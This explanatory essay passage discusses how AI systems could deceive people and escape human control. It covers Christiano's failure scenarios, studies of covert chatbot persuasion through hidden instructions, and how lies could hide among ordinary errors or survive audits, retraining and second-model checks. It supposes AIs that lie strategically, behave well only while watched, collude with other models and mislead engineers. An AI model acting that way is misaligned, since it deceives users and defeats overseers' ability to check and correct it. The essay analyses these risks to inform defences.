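These results show that false statements can serve a system's training goal, adapt to the audience and persist despite attempts at correction, without a controlling AI. They come from simulated users in scenarios where the researchers expected trouble, so they don't show how common such behaviour is in commercial chatbots. When Williams and colleagues gave the chatbot a private space to write out its reasoning, some of what it wrote was consistent with strategic manipulation, but it mostly justified whatever training had rewarded. A chatbot like this would lie about its safety record if users rated the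 lie highly, whereas a controlling AI would do so even if nobody rated its answers.

### Losing control without a single deceiver

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) applies this concern to a whole society. He doubts that an AI catastrophe would begin with a malicious system suddenly overpowering humanity, and describes two other ways one could happen.

The first happens slowly, as machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which is often only a rough stand-in for what they want. Clarke's short summary of the essay gives positive feedback as an example of such a measure. A company can easily measure whether customers feel less uncertain after talking to a chatbot, but it can hardly measure whether they understand the world better. As AI gets better at improving the measure, people could feel steadily better informed while their picture of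 the world gets worse.

In the second route, training may produce systems that try to expand their own influence, because such systems would have good reason to perform well while people are judging them. They could behave well for years and then suddenly fail together in a crisis. They would be controlling AIs that nobody had designed. The slow failure could also hide them, because a society that judges AI by measures that are easy to improve would see only good results.

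*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power even if no AI ever deceived them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and ideas spread through human minds. This gives people some influence over all three. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. For instance, a news site whose main readers are AI systems has little reason to write for humans.

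People who still own the machines and can still vote might change course, but they would first have to notice the problem and agree on what was happening, which is harder if they learn about it from the same AI systems. Neither work measures how likely its scenario is. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could end up as powerless as they would be under a controlling AI, so a loss of human influence would not by itself show that anyone had deceived them.

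### An experiment in covert steering

AI can be very persuasive in an open conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with championship debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive than the experts, apparently because it supplied more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

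True claims are not reliably more persuasive than false ones in such conversations. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that were free to lie could substantially raise belief in the theories as well as lower it.

Steering people without their noticing is harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, some participants' chatbots had hidden instructions for eight weeks to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept the normal chatbot, and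 some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert steering | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

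The shift of one point could easily be due to chance, and the shift in attitude was only just statistically significant. The effects were weak partly because the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. But more exposure didn't seem to change views much more. The third of participants with the most expected openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, yet their views shifted no further.

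Some users also sensed that something was wrong. The covert group rated its chatbot slightly more biased than the group with the normal version did, and was slightly less willing to keep using it. Cruder steering is easier to spot. In May 2025, people quickly noticed when the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

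In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. This is good evidence against large, obvious effects but weaker evidence against covert ones, since a campaign that worked without anyone noticing would leave little trace.

The experiment is reassuring about a company that quietly changes a chatbot's instructions to promote a policy, but less informative about a more capable AI pursuing its own aims. The researchers told their chatbot to be restrained and tested only one political issue. They also relied on written instructions alone, although further training can make a model more persuasive. An AI that chose its own topics, listeners and timing might persuade more effectively, or it might find just as few opportunities to persuade.

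An AI has many chances to influence users' views on a subject when they raise it themselves. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which in some cases had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as with basic income, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Someone who asks an AI about its safety record has also chosen the topic. A controlling AI might not need to change the public's mind if it could mislead the few engineers and officials who decide what it may do.

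People can also evaluate arguments more easily than false facts. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. Velez and colleagues' chatbot hid its purpose, but it gave people arguments about basic income to weigh against their own opinions. A journalist who reads the false claim that a model passed 40 of 40 tests can't judge it without finding the report.

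### How accidental errors could help a deceiver

Deliberate falsehoods are harder to detect when a model often makes mistakes. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 answers from a model with an ordinary error rate of 10%. The auditor expects about 100 errors, but the count typically varies by about nine through chance, so ten deliberate falsehoods would not stand out. If the ordinary error rate were 0.1%, the auditor would expect one error and would notice 11. Even an auditor who found one of the lies would probably call it a hallucination, because most false answers are hallucinations.

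Unintended distortion could also weaken the checks that might expose a controlling AI's deception, so the AI could benefit from distortion it didn't cause. People used to AI summaries rarely open the sources, and some of those sources may themselves copy from AI. If fakes have made the public doubt recordings and documents, a leaked test result will persuade fewer people too.

### Why a remedy for one may fail against the other

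Developers usually handle accidental errors by collecting reports and retraining the model. This could backfire with a controlling AI, because it could also learn from the reports which lies people catch. The filter in Williams and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect on a chatbot with no larger plan, sometimes leaving the less obvious manipulation in place.

Teaching models to say "I don't know" reduces guessing, but a controlling AI could also say it to avoid mentioning its failures. Checking its answers with a second model would not help if the two models were cooperating.

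Instructions, too, may fail with a controlling AI. Costello and colleagues found that telling models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. This is an easy and useful safeguard if a model follows its instructions, but a controlling AI might do so only when it expected someone to check.

Methods designed to catch deception can miss honest mistakes. If a model has learned from the press release that it passed every test, a perfect lie detector would let the claim through because the model represents it as true. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers become more political. This could expose a change in hidden instructions, but it would miss an error that had been there from the start.

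Independent records can help correct a distortion even when nobody knows its cause. If an outside laboratory ran the 40 tests and published the results where people could read them without relying on an AI, the journalist could find the three failures whether the model was mistaken or lying.
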